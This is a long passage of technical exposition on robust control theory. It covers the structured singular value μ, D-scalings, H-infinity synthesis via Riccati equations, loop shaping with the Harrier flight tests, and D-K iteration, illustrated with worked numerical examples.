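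Choosing the skew σ that gives the best margins can be misleading. For the cubic loop, σ = −2 gives a phase guarantee of about 29 degrees, compared with 25.8 for σ = 0. But MathWorks notes that the larger guarantee holds only if the gain rises by less than 3 dB, and recommends σ = 0 unless the engineer is mainly concerned about gain errors in one direction.

No single skew suits every kind of error. In the running example with σ = 0, α(ω) approaches 2 at high frequency but stays below it, so the disk never includes a phase shift of 90 degrees. The phase lag from any delay exceeds 90 degrees at a high enough frequency. This is harmless when |L| is small, but the symmetric test cannot show that. The multiplicative test proved stability for delays up to about 0.42 s because it allows any phase error where |T| is below one half.

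## The structured singular value

The tests so far handle one perturbation at a time, but most machines differ from their models in several places at once. Suppose that in the running example the pole is at 1 + δ₁ instead of 1, and that the actuator delivers (1 + Δ₂)u instead of u. The plant then obeys

dy/dt = y + w₁ + u + w₂, where w₁ = δ₁y and w₂ = Δ₂u.

With u = −3y, this gives y = (w₁ + w₂)/(s + 2). The known part of the loop therefore maps (w₁, w₂) to (y, u) through a matrix M, which is 1/(s + 2) times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−3, −3). The unknown part maps (y, u) back to (w₁, w₂) through a matrix Δ with rows (δ₁, 0) and (0, Δ₂). Δ has two zeros because the engineer knows that the pole error acts only on y and the actuator error acts only on u.

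The small-gain test does not use this knowledge. The largest singular value of M(iω) peaks at √5 ≈ 2.24, so the test guarantees stability for every 2×2 matrix Δ of size below 0.447, including matrices with no zeros. The true limit for the two separate errors is 1/2, so the test's bound is only slightly too low, but the gap depends on the choice of units. If y is in metres and the engineer rewrites the first channel in millimetres, the entry of M from w₂ to y grows by a factor of 1000 and the entry from w₁ to u shrinks by the same factor. The guaranteed error size then drops to about 0.002, although neither the machine nor the size of the errors has changed.

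### Collecting separate errors

Any number of errors can be pulled out of a model in this way. Let d be an outside disturbance and e the error signal the engineer cares about. Each perturbation receives a signal from the known system and returns another. Stacking these signals into vectors z and w gives

z = M₁₁w + M₁₂d, e = M₂₁w + M₂₂d, w = Δz,

where Δ has the individual perturbations as blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Eliminating z and w leaves

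e = (M₂₂ + M₂₁Δ(I − M₁₁Δ)⁻¹M₁₂) d.

Engineers call this a linear fractional transformation of Δ. It can represent parameters that appear in a denominator. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, write a mass on a spring with a damper in this form, with separate errors in the mass, the damping and the stiffness. The mass m(1 + cδ) enters the equations through its reciprocal, which equals

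1/m − (c/m)δ/(1 + cδ).

This fits the formula with M₁₁ = −c. Connecting several such components gives another linear fractional transformation, so an engineer can model each part of a machine separately and use software to combine the models. Even if nothing is known about the error inside each component, the Δ for the whole system is block-diagonal.

A block can be a full matrix, such as the unmodelled dynamics of a component with several inputs and outputs. It can also be a single number that appears several times, because one physical parameter often enters the equations in more than one place. In an example from NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025), the frequency of a bending mode takes up three equal diagonal entries. The blocks vary independently, an assumption that also underlies the rectangular uncertainty sets of robust reinforcement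 learning.

### Definition and stability test

Only M₁₁ matters for stability, so from here M means that part until performance comes in. The structured singular value of a matrix M, for a given block structure, is

μ(M) = 1 / min{σ_max(Δ) : Δ has the given blocks and I − MΔ is singular},

or zero if no such Δ makes I − MΔ singular. A larger μ therefore means that a smaller perturbation is enough to destroy stability. If Δ is one full complex block, μ equals σ_max(M), as the construction in the small-gain section showed. If Δ is a single complex number times the identity matrix, μ equals the spectral radius ρ(M), the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of M. Every other complex structure lies between these extremes, so

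ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ_max(M).

The robust stability test has the same form as the small-gain test. If M is stable, the loop is stable for every stable Δ with the given blocks and ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1 exactly when the peak of μ(M(iω)) over all frequencies is below 1. More generally, the loop stays stable for every such Δ whose norm is below the reciprocal of the peak.

In the running example, M is a column times a row, and for such matrices μ has an exact formula. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, show that if M = ab* and Δ is diagonal with complex entries, μ is the sum of the magnitudes of the products of matching entries of a and b. This gives

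μ(M(iω)) = (1 + 3)/√(ω² + 4),

which peaks at 2. Both errors may therefore have any size below 1/2. At δ₁ = 1/2 and Δ₂ = −1/2, the loop obeys dy/dt = 1.5y − 1.5y = 0 and is at the edge of stability. If the two errors have different bounds r₁ and r₂, the condition becomes r₁/2 + 3r₂/2 < 1. Setting either bound to zero recovers the earlier limits of 2 for the pole and 2/3 for the gain.

The gap between μ and the largest singular value can be much larger. Let M have rows (0, 10) and (0.1, 0), and let Δ be diagonal with entries δ₁ and δ₂. The determinant of I − MΔ is

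1 − δ₁δ₂,

which is zero only if δ₁δ₂ = 1. At least one of the two must then have magnitude 1 or more, so μ = 1. But σ_max(M) = 10, and the small-gain test allows only perturbations below 0.1. The Δ behind this figure has a single nonzero entry, 0.1, which feeds the first channel into the second. If the errors are physically separate, that path doesn't exist, and the small-gain test understates the tolerance tenfold.

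Rescaling recovers the lost factor. Multiplying M on the left by D = diag(1, 10) and on the right by D⁻¹ changes the entries 10 and 0.1 to 1, so the largest singular value of DMD⁻¹ is 1. This amounts to a change of units and leaves a diagonal Δ unchanged.

### Several loops at once

The same interaction between channels can make a loop much less robust than its individual margins suggest. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* gives an example that goes back to a 1978 paper by John Doyle. A cylindrical satellite spins about its axis, and a controller regulates its turning rates x₁ and x₂ about the other two axes, with one torque for each:

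dx₁/dt = 10x₂ + u₁ and dx₂/dt = −10x₁ + u₂.

The sensors measure x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂ − 10x₁. Feeding each measurement back with a gain of 1 cancels the coupling and puts both closed-loop poles at −1. With either loop closed, the loop transfer function of the other is 1/s, which has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees.

Now let the two torques be g₁ and g₂ times what the controller commands. The closed-loop poles are the roots of

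s² + (g₁ + g₂)s + g₁g₂ + 100(1 − g₁)(1 − g₂).

When one gain is exactly 1, the last term is zero and the loop is stable for every positive value of the other gain. With g₁ = 0.9 and g₂ = 1.1, the constant term is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so one pole moves to +0.005 and the satellite is unstable. Changing both gains by the same factor never destabilises the loop, so a test that varied them together would also miss the problem.

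A multi-loop disk margin detects it. Each loop gets its own factor f from the disk D(α, σ), with its own δ, and the algebra of the previous section again leads to

M = S + ((σ − 1)/2)I,

where S is now the matrix (I + L)⁻¹. The margin is the reciprocal of the peak of μ(M) for diagonal Δ. For the satellite with σ = 0, M at zero frequency has rows (−0.5, −10) and (10, −0.5). A test of one loop at a time uses only the diagonal entries, whose size of 0.5 gives the largest possible symmetric margin, α = 2. The entries of size 10 describe how each loop disturbs the other. With them included, μ peaks at about 10.02, so the margin is about 0.10. MathWorks computes 0.0997, which guarantees stability for gains between 0.905 and 1.105 or for phase shifts up to 5.7 degrees.

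Strong coupling does not always have this effect. NASA considers a plant in which the second input feeds into the first output with ten times its normal strength, but the first input does not affect the second output. Each loop alone again has infinite gain margin and 90 degrees of phase margin. The table gives each system's limit on relative errors at the plant inputs, calculated from T.

| Errors allowed | Satellite | Cross-feed plant |
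|---|---|---|
| In one input only | 1 | 1 |
| In both inputs, separately | 0.0995 | 1 |
| Any 2×2 matrix | 0.0995 | 0.196 |

In the satellite, a signal can pass from the first channel to the second and back, and it is amplified in both directions. In the cross-feed plant, only Δ can provide a return path, so separate errors are harmless, and the limit of 0.196 applies only if the real actuators are coupled. NASA leaves the engineer to judge whether such coupling is physically realistic, but advises that errors in one loop at a time are rarely, if ever, a good model.

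### Computing μ

μ has no known formula for most structures. Braatz, Young, Doyle and Morari proved in 1994 that computing it is NP-hard when some blocks are real parameters, and Toker and Özbay proved the same for purely complex blocks in 1998. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute μ exactly for every matrix in polynomial time. Software therefore computes lower and upper bounds on μ at each frequency.

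Any Δ with the right block structure that makes I − MΔ singular gives a lower bound on μ of 1/σ_max(Δ). For complex blocks, the spectral radius ρ(M) is also a lower bound, but it can be well below μ. In the running example at ω = 0, ρ(M) is 1, while μ is 2. Reversing the sign of the second row of M raises the spectral radius to 2, because both errors then act in the same direction. More generally, one can multiply M by any unitary matrix Q with the structure of Δ, and Packard and Doyle prove that the largest value of ρ(QM) is exactly μ.

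This Q is hard to find because a search can stop at a local maximum. The usual method is a power iteration, which multiplies trial vectors by M and its conjugate transpose in turn and realigns them block by block. With one full block, it becomes the standard iteration for the largest singular value. With several blocks, it can converge to a value below μ, sometimes even below ρ(M), or cycle without converging. Packard and Doyle still report that it works well on practical control problems, with computation that grows roughly as the square of the problem size. When it converges, it also gives the corresponding perturbation.

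The upper bound comes from rescaling. Let D be an invertible matrix with DΔ = ΔD for every Δ in the structure. For separate full blocks, D multiplies each channel group by its own constant. For a repeated number, the corresponding part of D can be any invertible matrix. Since I − DMD⁻¹Δ equals D(I − MΔ)D⁻¹, the two are singular for the same Δ, and so

μ(M) = μ(DMD⁻¹) ≤ σ_max(DMD⁻¹).

Engineers call these matrices D-scalings and look for the one that minimizes the right-hand side. In the running example, scaling the first channel by √3 gives exactly 2, whatever the original units were.

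This search has no false optima. Writing X = D*D, the bound σ_max(DMD⁻¹) < c is equivalent to

M*XM − c²X < 0,

meaning that the matrix on the left is negative definite. For a fixed c, the condition is linear in X, so the matrices X that satisfy it form a convex set, and standard solvers can find one if it exists. Repeating the search with different values of c gives the smallest bound. The matrix X is a certificate for that frequency, because anyone can check the inequality without repeating the search.

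Lall (2001), in *The structured singular value*, explains geometrically when this bound equals μ. For full blocks of size at most 1, some Δ can make I − MΔ singular only if there is a nonzero signal q for which every block receives at least as much energy as it must return. Subtracting the energy returned from the energy received gives one number per block, and μ < 1 means that no nonzero q makes all these numbers non-negative. A D-scaling proves this if its positive weights make the weighted sum of the numbers negative for every nonzero q. The weights then define a plane that separates the achievable combinations of numbers from the region where all of them are non-negative. If the achievable set is curved, the two sets may be disjoint even though no plane separates them.

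With three or fewer full complex blocks, a separating plane always exists and the upper bound is exact. It is also exact for one repeated complex number with at most one full block. For larger structures, the bound can exceed μ. Packard and Doyle describe a matrix with four 1×1 blocks whose best upper bound is 1, while an extensive search puts μ at about 0.873. The guaranteed tolerance is then about 13 per cent too small. With a repeated complex number and two 1×1 blocks, they construct cases in which the bound approaches 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 times μ. An upper bound above 1 therefore does not prove that a loop is fragile, and if the lower bound is below 1, the two bounds do not settle whether it is.

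### Real parameters and missed peaks

If a block stands for a physical parameter such as a mass, restricting it to real numbers removes the conservatism of covering it with complex perturbations. Scherer describes additional scalings that tighten the upper bound for real blocks, but warns that the lower bound becomes less reliable. If all blocks are real, the lower-bound algorithm often returns zero, which is uninformative.

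NASA applies the real test to a plant with a lightly damped bending mode at 13 rad/s. The model allows errors of 20 per cent in the mode's frequency and damping. The first controller reduces its gain before the resonance, and the second uses a notch filter to suppress a narrow band around 13 rad/s. The notch controller has the larger phase margin, 65 degrees against 55, and a gain margin of 2.31. But it becomes unstable when the mode's frequency falls by only 3.7 per cent, to 12.51 rad/s, and its damping falls by slightly less. The first controller tolerates errors of about 63 per cent in both parameters.

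Real parameters also make μ discontinuous. If the running example has only the pole error, then M = 1/(s + 2). A real δ₁ can satisfy 1 − Mδ₁ = 0 only where M(iω) is real, which is only at ω = 0. So μ is 1/2 at ω = 0 and zero at every positive frequency. Software that evaluates μ on a grid starting at 0.01 rad/s would compute zero at every point and report that the loop tolerates any pole, even though the loop becomes unstable once the pole reaches 3.

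With purely complex blocks, μ varies continuously with frequency, so such jumps do not occur, although a sharp resonance can still fall between two grid points. A common remedy for real parameters is to add a small complex part to each one. This widens the spike enough for a grid point to fall on it, but makes the result slightly pessimistic.

### Robust performance as robust stability

A loop can remain stable for every plant in the uncertainty set and still reject disturbances badly for some of them. Robust performance requires the weighted gain from the disturbance d to the error e to stay below 1 for every Δ in the set, where the engineer chooses the weights so that 1 is the acceptable level.

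The small-gain theorem, read backwards, turns this into a stability question. The gain of a stable system is below 1 exactly when no stable perturbation of size 1 or less can destabilise it. So imagine an additional full block Δ_P that feeds e back into d. It represents no physical error. With M now standing for the whole matrix of four parts, and F(Δ) for the transformation from d to e given earlier, the determinant splits into two factors:

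det(I − M diag(Δ, Δ_P)) = det(I − M₁₁Δ) · det(I − F(Δ)Δ_P).

The first factor is nonzero for all allowed Δ when the loop is robustly stable. The second is nonzero for all allowed Δ and Δ_P when the gain of F(Δ) is always below 1. Robust performance therefore holds exactly when μ(M) is below 1 at every frequency for the enlarged structure. Packard and Doyle call the underlying matrix result the main loop theorem. If the peak of μ(M) is instead c, the gain stays below c for all perturbations of size up to 1/c.

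For one loop with multiplicative error weight W₁ and performance weight W₂ on the sensitivity, Dahleh and colleagues reduce the test to

|W₁T| + |W₂S| < 1 at every frequency.

Taken alone, |W₁T| < 1 is the condition for robust stability, and |W₂S| < 1 is the condition for performance with the nominal plant. In the running example, suppose the relative error is at most r at all frequencies. Solving the full inequality for the largest sensitivity peak of any plant in the set gives 1/√(1 − 3r²) for r up to 1/2, and 1/(2 − 3r) for larger r.

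| Relative error r | Worst peak of S |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 5 |
| approaching 2/3 | unlimited |

At r = 0.6 the loop is still robustly stable, but some plant in the set amplifies certain disturbances fivefold.

NASA also analyses a plant with the same equations as the spinning satellite, but with a different controller. The spin rate is uncertain by 10 per cent, and each input has its own unmodelled dynamics. The loop remains stable for at least 2.21 times the modelled uncertainty, so the weakness found earlier came from the controller, not the satellite. The peak gain from reference to error is 1.13 for the nominal plant and about 2.16 for the worst plant in the set. The next section covers how to choose a controller that makes μ small, which is harder than testing one.

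### Perturbations that vary with time

The μ test assumes that each perturbation is a fixed linear system. It treats each frequency separately, so it cannot account for perturbations that change with time, which can move a signal from one frequency to another.

A variant of the 2×2 example shows how much difference it makes. Replace the entry 10 by h(s) = (s + 10)/(10s + 1) and the entry 0.1 by 1/h(s). At low frequency the entries are 10 and 0.1, and at high frequency they are 0.1 and 10. Their product is always 1, so μ = 1 at every frequency, and the loop tolerates any fixed diagonal Δ smaller than 1. But suppose M amplifies a low-frequency signal tenfold and the first block shifts it to a high frequency. The other channel then amplifies it tenfold again, and the second block shifts it back. The signal can keep circulating even if each block has a gain of only about 0.1.

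The D-scaling that proves μ = 1 in this example must vary with frequency, so it does not commute with a time-varying Δ. A constant D does commute, which allows the small-gain theorem, which also holds for time-varying systems, to be applied to DMD⁻¹. No constant D brings the peak gain of DMD⁻¹ below 10 here, so the guaranteed bound on the norm of Δ falls to 0.1.

In *Review of LFTs, LMIs, and μ*, Doyle, Packard and Zhou (1991) show that passing this constant-scaling test guarantees stability and performance for time-varying perturbations and for some nonlinear ones, which integral quadratic constraints treat more generally. They conjectured but could not prove that the test was also necessary for certain block structures. Alexandre Megretski and Jeff Shamma proved this for full blocks in the next few years, so the test is exact for arbitrarily fast variation, however many full blocks there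 are. It is also easier to compute than μ because it reduces to a single convex problem with no frequency grid.

The constant-scaling test may be far too strict for a parameter that drifts slowly. Doyle and colleagues point to results that use a bound on the rate of change to justify scalings that vary with frequency. Such scalings don't help in the running example, because scaling by √3 is best at every frequency. The limit of 1/2 on the pole and actuator errors therefore holds however fast the errors vary.

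## H-infinity synthesis and mu-synthesis

The tests so far apply to a given controller. In synthesis, the engineer states the requirements and then computes a controller that meets them. H-infinity synthesis handles requirements that can be expressed with a single norm, and mu-synthesis extends it to several separate model errors.

### The generalised plant

Both methods start from a generalised plant G, which contains everything in the loop except the controller. Its inputs are the outside signals d (references, disturbances and sensor noise) and the control signal u. Its outputs are the weighted errors e, which the engineer wants to keep small, and the measurements y. In block form,

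e = G₁₁d + G₁₂u, y = G₂₁d + G₂₂u, u = Ky.

Eliminating u and y gives the closed loop from d to e:

F(K) = G₁₁ + G₁₂K(I − G₂₂K)⁻¹G₂₁.

The closed-loop map F(K) from d to e is the linear fractional transformation of the previous section with K in place of Δ. The design problem is to find a controller K that stabilises the loop and makes ‖F(K)‖∞ < γ. If a perturbation Δ maps e back to d, a solution with γ = 1 makes the loop robustly stable by the small-gain theorem.

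### What the weights ask for

For a single loop, engineers often stack three weighted transfer functions, W_S S, W_U KS and W_T T, and minimise the norm of the stack. At each frequency the size of the stack is the square root of the sum of the three squared magnitudes, so a norm below γ implies

|S| < γ/|W_S|, |KS| < γ/|W_U| and |T| < γ/|W_T|.

Each weight is therefore the reciprocal of an upper bound. In *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, Bernharsson and Åström define nominal performance the same way, as |S| ≤ 1/|W_S| at every frequency.

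The weight on S limits the tracking error. A design example in *40 years of robust control* (2014), workshop slides by John Doyle, Keith Glover, Gary Balas, Roy Smith and others, uses

W_S = (s + 0.75)/(2s + 0.02).

This weight is 37.5 at zero frequency, so with γ = 1 the error for a constant reference must be below 2.7 per cent. The weight falls below 1 at about 0.43 rad/s, so the loop may amplify errors above that frequency. At high frequencies it tends to 1/2, which allows S to reach 2.

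KS is the transfer function from the reference to the control signal, so its weight limits actuator effort. This weight also sets the tolerance to additive model errors. The weight on T sets the tolerance to multiplicative errors and limits how much sensor noise reaches the output. Since S + T = 1, the engineer usually makes W_S large at low frequency and W_T large at high frequency.

Weights on the inputs describe the signals the machine will receive. Balas gives the example of a fighter pilot who can move a stick up to 3 inches at frequencies up to about 2 Hz. The weight 3/(s/(4π) + 1) converts a unit-size reference into such commands.

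A small enough stacked norm also guarantees robust performance. For one loop, the exact test from the previous section is |W_T T| + |W_S S| < 1. The sum of two magnitudes is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, so a stacked norm below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 is enough to pass the test.

### Two Riccati equations

The first general solution, from 1984, required several matrix equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers with many internal states. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, found a much simpler one. Let x be the vector of all internal states of the generalised plant, including those of the weights, and write

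dx/dt = Ax + B₁d + B₂u, e = C₁x + D₁₂u, y = C₂x + D₂₁d.

The paper assumes that e contains the whole control signal with unit weight, separately from C₁x, and that every measurement contains noise of unit weight, separate from the disturbances acting on x. It also makes standard assumptions about which unstable states the inputs can affect and which can be detected from the outputs. More general versions have longer formulas.

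Suppose first that the controller can measure x directly. Look for a symmetric matrix X that solves the Riccati equation (a quadratic matrix equation)

AᵀX + XA + C₁ᵀC₁ + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X = 0.

Differentiating xᵀXx along the motion, substituting this equation and completing the squares gives

d(xᵀXx)/dt = −|e|² + γ²|d|² + |u + B₂ᵀXx|² − γ²|d − γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx|².

If the system starts at rest and returns to rest, the left side integrates to zero, so

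‖e‖² − γ²‖d‖² = ‖u + B₂ᵀXx‖² − γ²‖d − γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx‖².

The control law u = −B₂ᵀXx makes the first term on the right zero, so ‖e‖ ≤ γ‖d‖ for every disturbance d. The signal γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx is the worst disturbance for this control law, and a later section uses it to interpret the problem as a game.

A real controller usually has to estimate x from y. This leads to a second equation with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged:

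AY + YAᵀ + B₁B₁ᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y = 0.

Doyle and colleagues prove that a stabilising controller with ‖F(K)‖∞ < γ exists exactly when

- the first equation has a stabilising solution X ≥ 0
- the second has a stabilising solution Y ≥ 0
- the largest eigenvalue magnitude of XY satisfies ρ(XY) < γ².

A solution is stabilising when the matrix A + (γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X, or its counterpart for Y, is stable. The third condition couples control to estimation, because the two may each be possible at a given γ but not together.

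When all three conditions hold, one suitable controller is

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + B₁d̂ + B₂u + ZYC₂ᵀ(y − C₂x̂), u = −B₂ᵀXx̂,

with d̂ = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx̂ and Z = (I − γ⁻²YX)⁻¹. It runs a copy of the model, assumes that the worst disturbance is acting, and corrects its estimate x̂ with each measurement. It has as many states as the generalised plant, so every state added to a weight is also added to the controller.

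This is called the central controller. A formula with a free stable transfer function Q, of norm below γ, gives all the other controllers. As γ tends to infinity, the central controller approaches the LQG controller, which minimises an average error. LQG controllers sometimes have tiny stability margins, which helped to motivate robust control.

### Searching for the smallest gamma

The theorem gives no formula for the smallest achievable γ, so software approximates it by bisection, repeatedly checking the three conditions at the midpoint between a value that passes and one that fails.

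The plant of the running example shows how this works. Let a disturbance d₁ act on the plant input and noise d₂ on the measurement, and penalise both the output and the control signal:

dx/dt = x + d₁ + u, y = x + d₂, e = (x, u).

Both Riccati equations become (1 − γ⁻²)X² − 2X − 1 = 0, so X = Y and the coupling condition is X² < γ².

| γ tried | X | X² | γ² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.55 | 6.51 | 16 | passes |
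| 2 | 3.10 | 9.59 | 4 | fails |
| 3 | 2.67 | 7.14 | 9 | passes |
| 2.5 | 2.81 | 7.87 | 6.25 | fails |
| 2.75 | 2.73 | 7.44 | 7.56 | passes |

The search converges to γ = 1 + √3 ≈ 2.732. The first two conditions hold for any γ above 1, so the coupling condition fails first as γ decreases. Doyle and colleagues expect this in most problems.

Near the optimum, Z becomes very large. For γ = 3 the central controller, written for negative feedback, is about 34.4/(s + 14.3), and for γ = 2.75 it is about 452/(s + 167). In the limit the pole goes to infinity and the controller becomes the constant gain K = 1 + √3. Designers usually stop slightly above the optimum, partly to avoid such fast controller poles.

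A similar search computes the H-infinity norm of a given stable system with matrices A, B and C. The norm is below γ exactly when the matrix with block rows (A, γ⁻²BBᵀ) and (−CᵀC, −Aᵀ) has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis. For T = 3/(s + 2), the eigenvalues are ±√(4 − 9/γ²), which lie on the axis when γ ≤ 1.5, so the norm is 1.5, matching the peak found earlier. Unlike a search over a frequency grid, the eigenvalue test can't miss a narrow peak.

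The two equations are still used. *High Performance Computing of SDRE models with Discrete Kalman Filtering* (2026) applies them to nonlinear plants by freezing the model at its current state. The theorem then applies to each frozen model separately, which doesn't by itself guarantee stability as the state changes.

### Matrix inequalities and fixed structures

Replacing the Riccati equations with matrix inequalities turns the existence conditions into a convex problem. The engineer can then drop some of the technical assumptions and add other convex requirements, but must use a general-purpose convex solver, which becomes slow for plants with many states.

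H∞ synthesis also remains convex under some restrictions on the controller's structure. *Structured H∞-Optimal Control for Nested Interconnections* (2013) derives convex conditions for controllers in nested systems. The paper argues that these conditions don't seem to reduce to Riccati equations, which would be faster to solve.

Engineers often want a simpler controller, such as one with three adjustable gains or far fewer states than the model. Software can tune the controller's parameters to reduce the H-infinity norm, but the problem is generally not convex, and the search may stop at a local optimum. The engineer therefore loses the assurance that no better controller exists, but keeps the robustness guarantee because the eigenvalue test still gives the norm achieved with the finished controller. Policy search for H-infinity controllers, covered in a later section, works on the same kind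 of problem.

### An exact case

For additive errors in the running example, the best controller is the constant K = 2. It gives

KS = 2(s − 1)/(s + 1).

On the imaginary axis |s − 1| = |s + 1|, so the gain is exactly 2 at every frequency. By the small-gain theorem, the loop tolerates every stable additive error Δ with norm below 1/2. The earlier gain K = 3 tolerates errors only up to 1/3.

The limit is exact. With the constant error Δ = +1/2, the real plant is

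1/(s − 1) + 1/2 = (s + 1)/(2(s − 1)),

so 1 + KP̃ = 2s/(s − 1). The closed loop has a pole at zero, and a constant disturbance makes the output drift without limit.

No linear controller can do better. The plant's pole makes L infinite at s = 1, so T(1) = 1 in every stable loop. Since P = 1/(s − 1),

KS = T/P = (s − 1)T = ((s − 1)/(s + 1)) · (s + 1)T.

The fraction has magnitude 1 on the imaginary axis, so KS has the same norm as (s + 1)T, a stable function whose value at s = 1 is 2. By the maximum modulus principle, the magnitude of a stable transfer function in the right half-plane cannot exceed its peak on the imaginary axis, so the norm of KS is at least 2 for every controller.

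The Riccati equations give the same answer. Here e is the control signal alone and d enters only through the measurement, so B₁ and C₁ are zero. Both equations reduce to 2X − X² = 0, with stabilising solution X = Y = 2, and the coupling condition becomes 4 < γ². (This problem breaks one of the technical assumptions of the 1989 theorem, but the formulas survive.)

The best gain depends on which errors the engineer wants to tolerate. For multiplicative errors, a constant gain K above 1 gives ‖T‖∞ = K/(K − 1), which keeps falling as K grows. An optimiser that minimised only this norm would raise the gain without limit, which the weight on KS prevents.

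### Loop shaping

Choosing several weights by trial and error can take a long time. H-infinity loop shaping instead lets the engineer choose the rough size of the loop transfer function at each frequency, as in classical design, and leaves the stability margins to the optimiser.

The method uses a different description of model error. Write the plant as P = N/M, where N and M are stable transfer functions with no common zeros in the right half-plane, and scale them so that |N|² + |M|² = 1 at every frequency. These are normalised coprime factors. For the running example they are

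N = 1/(s + √2) and M = (s − 1)/(s + √2).

The real plant is (N + Δ_N)/(M + Δ_M), where the errors Δ_N and Δ_M are both stable. An error in M can move a pole across the imaginary axis, so the set of possible plants may contain both stable and unstable ones.

The coprime factor margin b(P, K) is the largest bound on the combined size of Δ_N and Δ_M for which the loop remains stable. For one loop it satisfies

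1/b² = sup over ω of (1 + |K|²)(1 + |P|²)/|1 + PK|².

The margin b lies between 0 and 1. In the workshop slides, Glover proves that it guarantees a gain margin of at least (1 + b)/(1 − b) and a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin b. A value of 0.3 therefore guarantees a gain margin of 1.86 and a phase margin of 35 degrees.

Two ordinary LQG Riccati equations give the largest possible b without a search over γ. For the running example, this maximum is sin 22.5° ≈ 0.383, which K = 1 + √2 achieves. The table compares this gain with three others.

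| Gain K | Additive error tolerated | Multiplicative error tolerated | Coprime factor margin b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.316 |
| 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The design procedure has five steps:

1. Scale the inputs and outputs so that a unit change in each matters equally.
2. Plot the gain of the scaled plant against frequency.
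3. Multiply the plant by a weight W to get the desired shape, usually high gain at low frequency and low gain at high frequency.
4. Compute the K that maximises b(PW, K). If b is below about 0.2, change W and repeat.
5. Implement the controller WK.

Glover reports that margins above 0.2 to 0.3 are usually satisfactory, and that K then changes the chosen loop shape only slightly. A low b means the requested shape conflicts with the plant. The best margin is 0.41 for 10/(s² + 1). It is below 0.1 for 10(1 − s)/((s + 1)(s² + 1)), which has the same gain at every frequency but more phase lag.

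The same margin applies to the ν-gap, a distance between plants that ranges from 0 to 1. A controller with margin b stabilises every plant within ν-gap distance b of the model. In Glover's example, the ν-gap between 1/(s² + 1) and (1 − 0.5s)/(s² + 1.5) is 0.463. The best controller for the first plant has b = 0.556, so it also stabilises the second. The arcsine of the margin falls by at most the arcsine of the distance, so the controller's margin with the second plant is at least 0.11.

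### The Harrier flight tests

Engineers at Cambridge University used loop shaping to design a flight control law for the research Harrier jump jet in the Vectored thrust Aircraft Advanced flight Control (VAAC) programme. *Taking H control into flight* (Hyde and Glover, 1993) describes a controller for the aircraft's longitudinal motion and its trials in a piloted simulator. *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law* (Hyde, Glover and Shanks, 1995) reports that the law later flew successfully.

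For such tests, the aircraft's computer had full authority over every control except the airbrake, while a safety pilot in the front seat had standard Harrier controls, according to FlightGlobal's *Experienced Harrier test pilot John Farley evaluates control concepts*.

Much of the work lay outside the theory. In his chapter of *Flight Control Systems: Practical Issues in Design and Implementation*, Hyde recalls that the linear controllers had many states and that it was unclear how to adjust them as flight conditions changed. He notes in *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier* that the team initially switched between controllers. The coprime factor margin applies to each linear design at its own operating point, so it doesn't cover the switching. The flights are evidence that the complete system worked in the conditions tested.

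### D-K iteration

Loop shaping and H-infinity synthesis treat the model error as one block. Mu-synthesis looks for the controller that minimises the peak of μ for several blocks, usually including the performance block of the previous section. Since μ is hard to compute, engineers minimise its upper bound instead:

minimise ‖D F(K) D⁻¹‖∞ over both K and D,

where D is a scaling that commutes with Δ and may vary with frequency. Helmersson, in *Robust Multivariable Control*, says the gap between the bound and μ is typically about 15 per cent.

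Minimising over K and D together is not a convex problem, but each half is manageable. D-K iteration alternates between them:

1. Set D to the identity and compute K by H-infinity synthesis.
2. Hold K fixed and find the best D at each of many frequencies. This is the upper-bound calculation for μ.
3. Fit a stable transfer function with a stable inverse to those values.
4. Absorb D and D⁻¹ into the generalised plant and compute a new K.
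5. Repeat from step 2 until the norm is low enough or stops falling.

The fit in step 3 is fairly easy when each block needs one number, because only the magnitude of D affects the norm. It is harder for a repeated parameter, which needs a full matrix. The fitted transfer functions also add states to the generalised plant and therefore to the controller, which engineers often simplify afterwards.

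The iteration may stop short of the optimum because it changes only one of the two unknowns at a time. Balas gives an example from a 1985 paper by Doyle and Chu. A number Q stands in for the controller, and the closed loop is the matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (Q, 1). With D = diag(d, 1), the scaled matrix has rows

(−1, d) and (Q/d, 1).

For a fixed d, the best choice is Q = d², which makes the rows orthogonal and gives a largest singular value of √(1 + d²). For a fixed positive Q, the best choice is d = √Q. If the iteration starts at d = 1, it sets Q = 1, then d = 1 again, and the norm stays at √2 ≈ 1.41. Reducing d and Q together would bring the norm as close to 1 as desired, so the stopping point is not a local minimum.

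Balas says the procedure's biggest limitation is its lack of convergence to a global or even local minimum, but reports that it works well on many engineering problems. The applications he lists include the space shuttle's flight control system, missile autopilots, compact disc players and wind turbines. Wherever the iteration stops, the resulting controller is still guaranteed to have robust performance if its μ upper bound is below 1 at every frequency.

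### Limits that no controller escapes

Some specifications have no solution, however good the optimiser. The Bode sensitivity integral is the best-known limit. If L falls at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequency, every stable loop satisfies

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L).

For a stable L, the right side is zero, so reducing errors at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Unstable poles increase the total amplification.

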